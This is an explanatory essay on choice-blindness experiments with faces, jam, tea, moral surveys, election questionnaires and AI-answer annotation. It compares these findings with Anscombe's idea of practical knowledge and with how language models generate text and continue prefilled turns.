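# Choice blindness and confabulated ownership of actions: what they show about knowing what one does

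## What are choice blindness and practical knowledge, and why compare them?

Choice blindness is the failure to report that the option presented as one's choice is not the one chosen. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) named the effect in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, which describes an experiment with photographs. Each participant judged fifteen pairs of women's faces. The experimenter held up two pictures, the participant pointed to the face she found more attractive, and the experimenter laid the pictures down and slid one across the table. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to pass her the face she had just turned down. She picked it up and, when asked why she had chosen it, usually answered without remarking on any change. In the researchers' example, a participant who had picked a blond woman might say she chose the woman for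 her dark hair.

It is safest to use "choice blindness" to mean only that a person doesn't report the change, and to leave open whether she noticed it. The name suggests that she didn't see it, but an experimenter can record at the time only that she says nothing about it, and people keep quiet for many reasons.

Practical knowledge is the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's term for the knowledge an agent has of what she is doing when she acts intentionally. On Anscombe's view, people do not get this knowledge by watching themselves. If she is right, it is odd that swapping a card in a choice blindness experiment can change what people say they did.

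### Owning a choice and explaining it

A participant who accepts the wrong card treats the choice as hers. This report calls that ownership, and the term covers movements and utterances as well as choices. A person owns an act if she claims it or accepts it as hers. Whether she is to blame or liable for it is a separate question.

She then explains the choice. Her explanation is a confabulation if it is sincere but has no basis in what actually led her to choose. Someone who spots the swap and makes up a reason to spare the experimenter embarrassment is lying, not confabulating, because the explanation is insincere. A confabulated reason can still describe the card accurately. The woman on the card really does have dark hair, but her hair has no link to the choice.

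That link is hard for an observer to check, so Johansson and colleagues called a report an indisputable confabulation only when the participant cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Many reports were too general to assign to either face. Some fitted only the original face, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen it because the woman was smiling. So a person can accept the wrong card and still give a reason that fits their original choice.

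Conversely, people can confabulate a reason for a choice they really did make. For example, a man might buy a bottle of wine because the label caught his eye, but sincerely say that he chose it for the grape.

The participant might know three things: what she chose, why she chose it, and what she is doing as she points. If she chose the face on the left, her reason might be the smile, a likeness to a friend, or something she could not name. As she points, she is picking out the face on the left. She can lack any one of these kinds of knowledge while having the other two. People often know what they picked but have no idea why. Someone can also know what she is doing as she locks the front door, yet be unable to say ten minutes later whether she locked it.

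### Knowing without looking

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, begins with a simpler case than action, the position of one's own limbs. A person can ordinarily say whether his knee is bent or straight without looking at it. Nor does he rely on a sign that it is bent, such as a tingle, an example that Teichman (2022) quotes from her in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*. Observation in Anscombe's sense requires a sensation that one could describe separately and that is one's ground for what one says. When a person has no such ground and does not infer what he says from other things he knows, his knowledge is non-observational. It still counts as knowledge because he can get it wrong, as when someone else looks and tells him that his legs are not crossed.

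Her bolder claim is that intentional action is like this. She writes in the summary of one section, "I can say what I am doing without looking to see".

A teacher writing a date on a blackboard can say what she is writing with her eyes shut, whereas a pupil has to look at the board to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses writing on a board to convey the idea, and Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, adds that a teacher who has planned what to write knows it before she starts. She still needs her eyes to keep the line straight and to see whether the chalk has left a mark. Anscombe's claim is about how the teacher knows what she is doing, and it allows that she might write badly without looking.

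"Without observation" describes only how this knowledge does not arise, and the word "practical" is meant to complete the description. The pupil's knowledge comes from the board and is correct only so far as it matches the board. Anscombe, who borrows the distinction from Thomas Aquinas, calls such knowledge speculative because it is "derived from the objects known". Practical knowledge, by contrast, is "the cause of what it understands".

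The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reads Anscombe as meaning a formal cause, Aristotle's term for what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, not a force that moves the chalk. On this reading, the teacher's strokes on the board count as writing a date, rather than doodling or exercising her arm, because that is what she understands herself to be doing. Teichman disagrees and takes the important sense of "cause" to be the everyday one, in which a cause brings something about. On both readings, the teacher does not work out what she is doing from the result.

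The difference is clearest when something goes wrong. Suppose the board reads 1957 and the pupil, copying it down, writes 1975. The pupil has made a mistake about the board and should correct his notes. Now suppose the teacher means to write 1957 on the board but writes 1975. Asked what she is writing, she answers "1957". Her answer does not match the board, but she should correct the board, not her answer. Anscombe makes a similar point with a shopping list, and says the mistake is in the performance, not in the judgement.

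The claim covers only what the agent does intentionally, and for Anscombe an act is intentional only under descriptions that the agent herself grasps. The teacher knows that she is writing a date, but she may not know that she is blocking somebody's view, or which muscles are contracting in her arm. If the pupil at the back asks "Why are you standing in my way?" and the teacher sincerely replies that she was not aware she was doing so, then she was standing in the pupil's way, but not intentionally. She can also know what she is writing without thinking about it.

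Philosophers dispute the claim even in this narrow form. Some deny that a person who acts for a reason must know what she is doing. Others question whether practical knowledge has to be non-observational. Teichman thinks that Anscombe used "practical" and "non-observational" to describe different aspects of the same knowledge. Schwenkler argues in *Understanding ‘Practical Knowledge’* that an agent's knowledge of what she is doing can rest on perception and still be practical, because of its role in bringing the action about. If he is right, evidence that people rely on sight and hearing to know their own actions would count against the claim that this knowledge is non-observational, but not against the claim that it is practical.

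When the participant with the photographs points at a face to choose it, she acts intentionally, so Anscombe's claim should cover what she does. While she points, her knowledge of what she is doing cannot depend on the card, because she has not yet received it. Yet once she has the card, her account of the choice fits the card. She seems to be using it to find out what she herself did, as the pupil uses the board to find out what somebody else did.

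But the card changes only after the person has pointed. The experimenter's question, "Why did you choose her?", is about a finished act, so the answer depends partly on memory. Teichman leaves the past-tense question out of his account of Anscombe for this reason. A person could forget her choice within seconds and still have known exactly what she was doing when she made it.

### How a language model writes

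Language models are relevant here because of how they produce text. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A sampling step then picks one token according to those probabilities, and the program appends it to the text. The model takes the whole lengthened text as its next input, and the cycle repeats until the sampling step picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

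In symbols, the model computes

P(x_t | x_1, x_2, …, x_{t−1}),

the probability of the next token x_t given all the tokens before it. The formula has no separate term for who wrote those earlier tokens. In practice the software stores intermediate results for the earlier text, so that it need not repeat the work at every step. This saves time but does not alter the principle, because the stored results depend on the same text.

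Suppose a user asks a language model whether Otto or Felix is the better name for a cat. The model gives "Otto" a probability of 55 per cent and "Felix" 45 per cent, and the sampling step happens to pick "Felix". At the next step "Felix" is part of the input, and the model goes on to produce reasons in favour of Felix, even though it had given "Otto" a slightly higher probability. The sampled name affected the model's computation only once it was in the text.

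A model's transcript is all the text it has as input, including what it has already produced. In a chat, the transcript also includes the user's messages, any instructions from the developer, and markers that show where each turn begins. These markers are only labels, and anyone who controls the input can put text after them. A prefill is text that someone else puts in the model's turn and that the model then continues as if it were its own. Developers ordinarily use prefills for purposes such as making every reply start in a fixed format. In the cat example, a developer could insert "I would go for Otto, because" just after the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model would most likely give a reason for choosing Otto.

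This looks much like handing someone the wrong card, except that the participant made a choice before the swap, whereas a model whose turn opens with a prefill may not have made one. A closer match would be to let the model answer, change its answer in the transcript, and then ask it to explain the altered answer.

### The contrast

These materials can be used to argue that people and language models differ sharply in how they know what they do. On this argument, a person knows her act in doing it, and her knowledge shapes the act rather than waiting for the result. A language model has its own words only as part of the transcript, after the sampling step has picked them, and it computes any later statement about them from that transcript. It is like a pupil reading the blackboard rather than the teacher writing on it, and in Anscombe's terms its knowledge of its own words is speculative.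 If so, changing the transcript should change the model's account of what it said, whereas changing the words on the blackboard would not change what the teacher thought she was writing.

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues that we can credit chatbots with knowledge because they answer correctly, but that they do not base what they say on that knowledge, and that more data and training will not fix this. This related claim is about whether knowledge guides speech, while the contrast drawn here is about how a speaker knows what it has said. A system could have a defect in one of these abilities without having a defect in the other.

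In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. The same is true of "learns" and "reading", which in the contrast need mean only that the transcript is the model's input and that its later output depends on it.

The argument compares a person in the middle of an act with a model that has already produced its sentence, but a person whose act is over may need a record too. The claim about models is also less secure than the formula makes it seem. The network computed probabilities for the next token at every earlier position, and traces of that computation can remain available at later steps, so a model may have more to go on than the words alone. Choice blindness seems to cast doubt directly on the claim about people, as do cases in which people claim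 movements or words they did not produce as their own.

Do these findings show that people know their own actions partly by observation? If so, how much does that weaken the contrast between a human agent and a language model?

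## What happens when a person's choice is secretly swapped?

In the photograph experiment, the experimenter hid a second card, showing the other face, behind each picture he held up. After the participant pointed to a picture, he slid the card hidden behind it towards her and covered the picture with his sleeve. The hidden card lay face down on the table for about two seconds before she picked it up.

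Johansson and colleagues told their 120 participants that the study was about choice and facial attractiveness, and that the experimenter would sometimes ask for the reasons behind a choice. They did not say on which trials this would happen. The swaps always came at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth of the fifteen pairs. The experimenter asked for reasons on those three trials and on three others without a swap, to compare how people explain a choice they made with how they explain one they did not make.

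The researchers also varied viewing time and how similar the two faces were, since either might make a swap easier to spot. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and the rest took as long as they liked. Some participants saw a more similar set of pairs and others a less similar set, which independent raters gave average scores of 5.7 and 3.4 on a scale from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar).

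### How often people noticed

The researchers excluded two participants who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter had performed it badly. The other 118 went through 354 manipulated trials, in which the pictures were swapped. In 46 of these, or 13 per cent, the participant indicated during the trial that something had gone wrong with her choice. The researchers counted this as concurrent detection even if she did not say that someone had switched the pictures.

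The researchers then interviewed everyone to find retrospective detections, which participants report only afterwards. They began with open questions, such as whether anything about the experiment had seemed odd, and ended by revealing the trick and asking whether the participant had noticed it. Participants who said yes could go through their pictures and pick out the ones they thought were wrong. The researchers counted any swapped card a participant picked, even if she also picked unswapped ones. By this generous count, participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps in total. If the researchers had stopped after asking whether anything was odd, they would have recorded only one retrospective detection. Some participants who spoke up only when prompted may have noticed a swap at the time and kept quiet, a possibility called covert detection.

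Participants spotted swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. This counts against the simplest explanation, that people mixed up two women who looked alike. Having five seconds instead of two made no difference either, but people who took as long as they liked noticed more swaps. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they detected no more than 27 per cent of the swaps during the trial.

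They probably did look at the card. In an earlier version of the experiment on a computer screen, Johansson and colleagues tracked the eyes of eighteen people choosing between male faces. They looked at the pictures both while choosing and while explaining their choices, but still missed 63 per cent of the swaps.

### Why later trials do not count

Someone who catches one swap starts looking out for others. Suppose ten people each meet three swaps, and two of them notice all three. That makes six detections in thirty trials, or 20 per cent. But four of the six came from people who already suspected a trick. If the researchers discard those four trials, two detections remain in 26, or about 8 per cent.

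Johansson and colleagues therefore also calculated detection rates without the trials that followed a person's first detection, and the overall rate was significantly lower. But this correction may understate how often people notice the swap, because if some people are more observant than others, it excludes more of their trials.

The share of swaps that people notice also differs from the share of people who notice at least one. In another of the computer versions, 22 people each had five choices between female faces swapped. They detected 32 per cent of the swaps, or 20 per cent after the correction, but 13 of the 22 people detected at least one.

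All these figures come from people who had no reason to be suspicious. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps at once if they had been asked to look for them. The participants could tell the faces apart, but on most trials they did not check the card against their choice, or did not say so if they did.

### The reasons people gave

Johansson and colleagues found no difference in emotionality, specificity (how detailed an explanation was) or certainty between people's explanations of swapped choices and their explanations of choices they had made. One would expect a person explaining a choice she never made to hesitate, say less or sound less sure. Independent raters scored transcripts of the explanations from 1 to 5 on each measure, without knowing which ones followed a swap. Average scores were close to the middle of the scale, so the similarity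 was not merely a result of everyone being bored and having little to say.

People were also no more likely to laugh or to fail to give a reason after a swap, and their answers were about as long. They used the past tense about as often, although someone merely describing the card in her hand would have had less reason to. The one difference the raters found was that people reflected on their own choice more often after a swap, typically by questioning their motives, but they did this in only 5 per cent of the explanations.

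These ratings concern how people spoke. The researchers also compared what people said with the two faces, and they matched an explanation to a face only if all the raters agreed.

When a participant cites something that only the woman in the swapped-in photo has, such as earrings, she must have taken this reason from the photo after choosing. If she is sincere, this shows that a person can give and believe a reason that played no part in her choice. It doesn't settle whether she has forgotten the first face, or whether she is wrong about which woman she chose or has come to prefer the second.

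The participant who praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman cannot have got the smile from the card, so she must have retained something from her original choice. Johansson and colleagues call this an unquestionable case of truthful report, which is too strong. The woman she chose did smile, but the smile may have played no part in the choice. The remark does prove that a person can accept the wrong card as hers while she still has information about her choice from another source, so even if she relies on the card to learn what she did, she does not rely on it alone.

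How often what people say still reflects their original choice may depend on the task. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* analysed what people said about investment and pension choices when they had not detected a swap. The researchers judged that 62 per cent of the responses kept to the person's initial preference and 20 per cent implied a significant change of preference. So even people who miss a swap may still defend what they originally wanted.

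Comparing a participant's explanation with the photographs can reveal confabulation only when the photographs were swapped. If she praises the earrings of a woman she did choose, researchers can't tell from her answer whether the earrings attracted her or she only just noticed them. To tell these cases apart, they would need to find a difference in how the two kinds of explanation are worded.

### Looking for a difference in the words

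Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) looked for such a mark in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. The title refers to a 1977 paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct insight into why they do things. Johansson's team repeated the face experiment with eighty new participants, who had four seconds for each pair and detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. After removing the detected swaps and unusable recordings, the team had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones.

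The researchers collected short and long explanations. For the short ones, which averaged 20 words, the experimenter asked for a reason and then said as little as possible. For the long ones, which averaged 97, he nodded, said "yes, yes" and asked what else the participant had thought of, for up to a minute. The researchers hoped that participants with nothing real to report would reveal this if they had to keep talking.

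The researchers then analysed the participants' speech using more than thirty measures. Some were signs of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", "I suppose" and silences of over half a second. Others came from research on lying, which had found that liars refer to themselves less often. The researchers also measured word length and variety of vocabulary, because explaining a choice one never made might take extra effort and leave less for choosing words.

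The researchers found two differences, both only in the long explanations. Nouns made up 8.9 per cent of the words when people explained a real choice and 7.8 per cent when they explained a swapped one. For positive adjectives, such as "beautiful", the figures were 4.7 and 3.7 per cent. Neither difference appeared when the researchers checked the explanations from the 2005 experiment.

Chance could easily have produced both. By the usual standard, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. Someone who runs thirty such tests on pure noise will find one or two significant differences on average. A common safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests:

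0.05 / 30 ≈ 0.0017.

The p-values were 0.019 for nouns and 0.016 for positive adjectives, far above that threshold. Even if the difference in adjectives is real, it may not be a result of confabulation. Johansson and colleagues point out that people who had missed a swap were talking about a face they had liked less, so they may have had fewer nice things to say about it.

The researchers also compared the meanings of the explanations using latent semantic analysis, which relies on the tendency of words with related meanings to occur near the same other words. A program analyzed a million words of Swedish text and gave each word a position in a space of 150 dimensions, with words that occur in similar contexts close together. The researchers placed each explanation at the average position of its words, then measured the distance between the average position of explanations for real choices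 and that of explanations for swapped ones.

Any two groups of explanations will lie some distance apart, even if someone sorts them by tossing a coin. So the researchers shuffled the explanations between the groups 200 times, measured the distance each time, and calculated

t = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ,

where μ₁ is the distance between the real groups, μ₀ is the average distance between the shuffled groups, and σ is the standard deviation of the shuffled distances. A large t means that the real groups are further apart than chance would put them.

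In his doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness*, Petter Johansson (2006) reports that the semantic analysis found no difference between the two kinds of explanation. It did find a clear difference between men's and women's explanations, as did several of the word counts. He takes this to show that the methods were sensitive enough to pick up differences in these texts, but a mark of confabulation might be subtler than the difference between how men and women talk about faces.

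### What the similarity shows

Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and Johansson and colleagues admit that they depart from this textbook rule by treating the failure as a finding. They do so because they and other researchers had expected huge differences. The raters' scores, the word counts and the semantic analysis showed almost none, so a large difference in the language now looks unlikely.

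The explanations may be so alike because people report their original reasons whichever card they are holding. Johansson and colleagues consider this strained, since the explanations often fit the card well and some mention features that only the swapped-in face has.

Johansson suggests instead that the same process may produce both kinds of explanation. If people make up their reasons after a swap, they may also make them up after an ordinary choice, where nobody notices because the card is the one they chose. In their 2005 paper, he and his colleagues had already raised a "radical" reading, on which confabulation is the norm and anyone who thinks people report their reasons truthfully has to argue for it.

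The similarity of the wording is weak support for this. Johansson and colleagues themselves mention research on lying in which untrained people did no better than chance at telling lies from truths, and finely tuned software was right only about 60 to 65 per cent of the time. Those results don't show that honest people are making things up. A true statement and a false one can sound the same because the wording need not show how the speaker came to say it. Word counts can't separate true statements from false ones either, since "She had dark hair" adds the same number of words whether the woman the speaker chose was dark or blond.

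The two groups were also doing much the same thing, holding up a photograph of a woman and saying what was attractive about her. It would not be surprising if they made similar remarks about eyes and noses.

Even if Johansson is right about the process, people's explanations could still be correct more often for real choices than for swapped ones. A woman who looks at the face she chose and infers that she liked the smile may well be right, since the smile was there when she chose. After a swap, she would be making the same inference from a face she didn't choose.

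A fluent, detailed and confident explanation is poor evidence that the speaker knows why she chose as she did, because people gave explanations like that for choices they had not made.

### Is it only the reasons that people get wrong?

Moore and Haggard (2006), who study the sense of agency (the experience of controlling one's own actions), published a commentary alongside the text analysis. They accept that participants confabulated, but they distinguish knowing why one acted from knowing that one is acting and what one means to do. They argue that people often make up reasons but are rarely wrong about the action itself, unless they have brain damage or someone has contrived a confusing situation. For instance, someone who feels guilty commonly invents an excuse for what she did without denying that she did it.

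Moore and Haggard cite an experiment by the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried and colleagues, who electrically stimulated a part of patients' brains that helps prepare movement. At low currents, patients reported an urge to make a particular movement, and at higher currents they made it. Moore and Haggard reason that if people worked out that they were acting only from seeing or feeling themselves move, the patients should have had nothing to report before the movement began. This is a good argument against the idea that every experience of agency comes after the movement. But an urge produced by an electrode is very different from Anscombe's practical knowledge, which concerns intentional action.

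The distinction between reasons and actions helps only partly with the photographs. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the participant is wrong about having pointed, or about having pointed in order to choose a face. But when she accepts the card, she also accepts that it shows the face she chose, and it doesn't. Her error, if it is one, seems to concern what she chose as well as why, and it doesn't clearly fit under either actions or reasons.

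Moore and Haggard also doubt that the experiment reveals much about ordinary life. Few people care deeply which of two strangers is prettier. A participant holding the wrong card could accept that she hadn't got the face she wanted, or she could find new reasons to count her choice as a success. They suggest the second is easier when so little is at stake. She might also suspect a mismatch but not want to tell the experimenter. They propose testing choices that matter more, such as moral decisions.

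In their reply, Johansson and colleagues deny that their method implies that all introspection is confabulation. Their results suggest only that introspection about some decisions may sometimes be confabulation. They would have preferred to find clear differences between the two kinds of explanation, because they could then have begun to describe what a truthful explanation looks like.

They are less sympathetic to the objection that the task is artificial. They point out that people judge faces all the time and that many have strong opinions about them. In Haggard's own experiments, by contrast, people watched a revolving clock hand and judged the exact moment at which they felt the urge to move a finger. They agree that a swapped card is a strange thing to encounter, but argue that a person's action and her account of it are so closely linked in everyday life that it takes something strange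 to separate them.

The researchers answer the suggestion that participants noticed the swap and kept quiet by pointing out that many were astonished to learn of the trick. By then they had tested close to 500 people. In the 2005 experiment, they also asked participants who had reported nothing whether they would notice such a swap, and 84 per cent said they would. That would be an odd thing to say after seeing the swap and hiding it. This is a reasonable argument against deliberate concealment, but a participant with only a vague feeling that something was off could also have said they would notice.

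### Jam and tea

The reply also mentions a new experiment that moved the trick from the laboratory to a supermarket in the Swedish city of Lund. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) report in *Magic at the marketplace* that they set up a tasting stall and posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea. They recruited 180 passing shoppers, aged 16 to 80.

To swap the jams, the researchers made each jar by gluing two small containers together bottom to bottom, with a lid at each end and a different jam in each half. A paper wrapper hid the join. One jar might have cinnamon-apple at the top and grapefruit at the bottom, and the other jar the reverse. A shopper tasted a spoonful from the first jar and rated it. While one experimenter talked to her, the other screwed the lid back on and turned the jar upside down as he returned it to the table. They did the same with the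 second jar. She then said which jam she preferred, tasted again from the jar she had picked and explained her choice, but that jar now had the other jam on top. For tea, shoppers smelled the samples instead of tasting them.

Each shopper compared one pair of jams and one pair of teas, and the experimenters made a swap in only one of the two pairs. Because a first swap could not make anyone suspicious of a second, these results do not need the correction that the photograph results did.

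| How shoppers detected the swap | Jam | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| Raised a concern on tasting or smelling the swapped sample | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Said at the end that they had noticed | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| Only remarked that the sample seemed different, such as stronger or sweeter | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| All forms | 33.3% | 32.2% |

The bottom row of the table counts detections generously, because it includes shoppers who found the jam sweeter the second time but still took it to be the jam they had chosen. Without them, the detection rate is about 21 per cent for both products.

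Hall and colleagues had picked pairs that people could tell apart. The most different were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, and teas that smelled of mango and of Pernod, an aniseed spirit. Shoppers still raised a concern on the spot in no more than a fifth of the trials with these pairs, and they detected fewer than half of the swaps by all measures combined. They detected significantly more swaps in these pairs than in the most similar ones, such as blackcurrant and blueberry. Similarity had made no difference with the faces, so it seems to matter for some choices and not for others, or perhaps the face pairs did not vary enough to show an effect.

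The shoppers thought they could tell the samples apart. Asked how easy it was, on a scale from 1 to 10, they gave average ratings of 7.3 for jam and 8.0 for tea. Those who had missed a swap found it no harder than those who had not had one, and were just as confident in their choice. But these ratings don't show that the shoppers could tell the samples apart, and the researchers did not test whether they could.

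The experiment also partly answers the objection that nothing was at stake. Half the shoppers knew they would take home a jar or packet of whatever they chose, and Hall and colleagues expected them to pay more attention and catch more swaps. The gift made no difference for jam, but tea shoppers who expected a gift detected 19.6 per cent of the swaps, against 46.3 per cent for the others. People may be reluctant to complain about a present. The researchers think it more likely that the gift encouraged people to be truthful, and that some of those without one claimed to have noticed a swap when they hadn't. If so, the overall detection rates are too high. Neither explanation accounts for why the gift had this effect only for tea.

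A free packet of tea raises the stakes only slightly. Hall and colleagues accept that choice blindness has a limit, and joke that everyone would notice if the minister swapped their partner at the altar. Many choices fall between jam and marriage in importance, including the moral decisions that Moore and Haggard had asked about.

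## Does it happen with moral, political and written judgements, and does it last?

Most people have had to defend a moral or political opinion, unlike a preference for jam, so one would expect them to notice if a form showed the opposite of what they thought. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested this on 160 people in a park.

Each person rated twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare before their personal integrity. Others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should forbid mass surveillance of email as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

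The first page of the survey had a slip of paper lightly glued to it. The slip showed some of the statements, and the page beneath showed the same statements with their meaning reversed. When the participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there. When she turned back to the first page, her ratings were unchanged but were now beside the opposite statements. If she had given 8 to forbidding surveillance, the form now showed an 8 for permitting it.

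The experimenter asked her to read out and explain three of her answers, two of which had been reversed. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter first summed up each answer in a question, such as "so you do agree that…?"

Participants corrected 34 per cent of the reversed principles and 49 per cent of the reversed issues on the spot. The figures rise to 44 and 50 per cent if we include cases where they said afterwards that something had felt wrong. These rates are much higher than the 13 per cent of swaps that people caught on the spot in the 2005 photograph experiment, but 69 per cent of participants still accepted at least one reversed answer.

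Hardly anyone who corrected an answer suspected a trick. They said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Such mistakes are common on forms, which may be why people object more readily to a wrong answer than to a wrong photograph.

People who accepted a reversed answer usually argued for it. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and judged where each speaker stood on the nine-point scale. Their judgements matched the ratings on reversed answers at least as closely as they matched the ratings on unaltered ones. By all three raters' judgements, 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

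In the financial study, by contrast, most explanations after an undetected swap still matched the original preference. The procedure may explain some of the difference, because the participants in the park had read the reversed statement aloud and heard the experimenter attribute the reversed view to them before they explained themselves.

### Moving voters across the divide

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used the method in the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 general election campaign, when a left-wing and a right-wing coalition were competing for power. They analysed the answers of 160 people, 113 of whom had their answers altered. Participants marked how they intended to vote on a 100-millimetre line from certain support for one coalition to certain support for the other. They then rated twelve statements on which the coalitions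 disagreed, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased".

Meanwhile, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other coalition, then stuck it over the participant's answers by sleight of hand. This altered an average of 6.8 of the twelve answers. Participants each gave reasons for about four of the altered answers and corrected only 22 per cent of those they discussed.

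The experimenter then laid a coloured template over the form and, with the participant, added up how many answers favoured each coalition. For 92 per cent of participants, the total now favoured the side they had not supported, and all of them accepted it as theirs. Their acceptance of the total adds little to their acceptance of the individual answers. As Hall and colleagues point out, the adding was done in full view, so anyone who accepted the answers had to accept their sum.

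When participants marked their voting intention again, it had moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false total, even though a total does not determine how someone votes. In the control group, who saw their real answers, it moved 1.7 millimetres towards the real total.

The researchers conclude that 48 per cent of participants were open to changing sides. This includes 12 per cent who were undecided before the experiment and stayed undecided after it. Only 10 per cent switched from one coalition to the other, while 19 per cent went from supporting a coalition to being undecided and 6 per cent did the reverse.

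Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar experiment shortly before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Trained magicians altered the answers of 56 people in Buenos Aires, who detected 40 per cent of the altered answers they discussed. None of those who had named a candidate changed their vote. If they had switched as often as the Swedes, five or six would have changed.

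An online version with more than 3,000 participants had the same outcome. People who saw altered answers missed 55 per cent of them, but only 5 per cent changed their voting intention. Among people who saw no altered answers, 3.9 per cent did, and the difference could be due to chance. However, the website told everyone that a complex algorithm had matched them with the other candidate, which is less persuasive than counting up one's own answers.

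In Buenos Aires, people who stayed with their candidate mostly said that they could never vote for the other party, or that the survey left out what mattered to them. About half of the Swedes whose vote did not change cited their ideology or how they had voted before. A person can accept a false record of her opinions on taxes and hospitals without taking it as a guide to whom she supports, because she has other reasons for her vote.

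### Does a strong opinion protect people?

Participants in the moral survey were more likely to correct a reversed answer the more strongly they had agreed or disagreed with the statement. But they still missed 31 per cent of reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9, the most extreme ratings.

This modest protection may not come from the strength of the opinion. Reversing a statement turns a rating of 9 into a 1 but a 6 into a 4, so people with extreme views faced a much larger change. Hall and colleagues note this problem and suggest moving every rating by the same distance.

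The Argentine website had a similar flaw. It showed every altered answer at 40 or 60 on a scale of 100, whichever was on the other side of the midpoint, so an answer of 95 moved 55 points and an answer of 55 moved only 15. Participants detected about a quarter of the changes to their weakest opinions, and the rate rose by more than 40 percentage points as opinions grew stronger. In their face-to-face experiment, Rieznik and colleagues estimated that detection rose only from 14 to 40 per cent across the whole range of agreement. That is too low to support their conclusion that it is almost impossible to trick people about the statements they agree with most strongly.

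It is unclear whether the size of the change matters. In the Swedish election survey, participants corrected large changes no more often than small ones. But in an experiment on eyewitness memory (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017, *Self-delivered misinformation*), the answers people corrected had been altered more than those they accepted.

People's descriptions of themselves poorly predict whether they will notice that their answers have been reversed. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did not catch more reversals, and neither did Swedish voters who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, also found no link with political involvement, although people with better analytical skills corrected more altered answers.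 The one exception was in the moral survey, where politically active people caught more reversals when the statements were about current issues than when they were about general principles.

### Judging answers written by AI

Developers of language models often pay people to pick the better of two answers, then train the model on those choices. These workers are judging unfamiliar text on someone else's behalf, so they are not reporting a taste or defending a conviction.

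Wu (2026), in the preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited fifty people online for a task of this kind. Each picked the better answer from each of twenty pairs. After ten of the choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice in writing. In four of these ten cases, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. The page showed neither the other answer nor whether they had picked A or B.

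Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9 per cent. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised the brightness detail as specific and accurate.

Wu used language models to classify which answer each justification was about, then checked the results by hand. Of the 200 justifications, 42 drew on the swapped answer and 71 were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". Another 69, or 34.5 per cent, drew on the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though the participant had reported no swap. For example, one person praised an answer for going into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, but only her original choice contained that detail.

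Wu treats these 69 justifications as signs of implicit detection, meaning that some part of the person had registered the swap. A simpler explanation is that the participants had just compared two texts and wrote down the reason they already had in mind, without rereading the answer. If so, they did not detect the swap, but they also did not rely on the page to know what they had chosen. Among the undetected swaps with a traceable justification, 69 justifications drew on the original choice and 42 on the false record.

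These numbers should be read with some caution. The boundaries between the groups are blurred. When Wu had a second set of language models review the justifications traced to the swapped answer, the models moved thirteen to other groups. The sample is also small. Wu's 95 per cent confidence interval for missed swaps, 86 to 94 per cent, treats the 200 trials as independent, but they came from fifty people, eleven of whom made all 18 detections. Another nine people described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, though they had not objected at the time.

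Many participants may also have had no firm preference. Their choices agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. Real annotation sites often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot. The 9 per cent figure therefore applies to people with weak preferences and little to check them against.

### Choosing again

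In all these experiments, people gave their explanations with the false record in front of them. If they were only going along with the record, they should return to their own view once it is gone.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson and colleagues tested whether misleading people about a choice affects their later choices. Participants chose between pairs of faces, and the researchers misled them about some of their choices. Participants later chose between the same pairs again, without a card showing their earlier choice. If being misled had no lasting effect, they should have repeated their first choice as often after being misled as after an ordinary trial. Strandberg and colleagues report that participants instead became more likely to choose the face they had falsely been told they preferred.

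Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, suspect that the procedure produced some of this effect. Right after each choice, participants rated how attractive the two faces were, and the face presented as their choice always came first. A participant could save effort by giving the first face the higher score, and would then have a false rating as well as a false choice to be consistent with. The researchers shuffled the faces for a second round of ratings, but the first round could still have influenced it.

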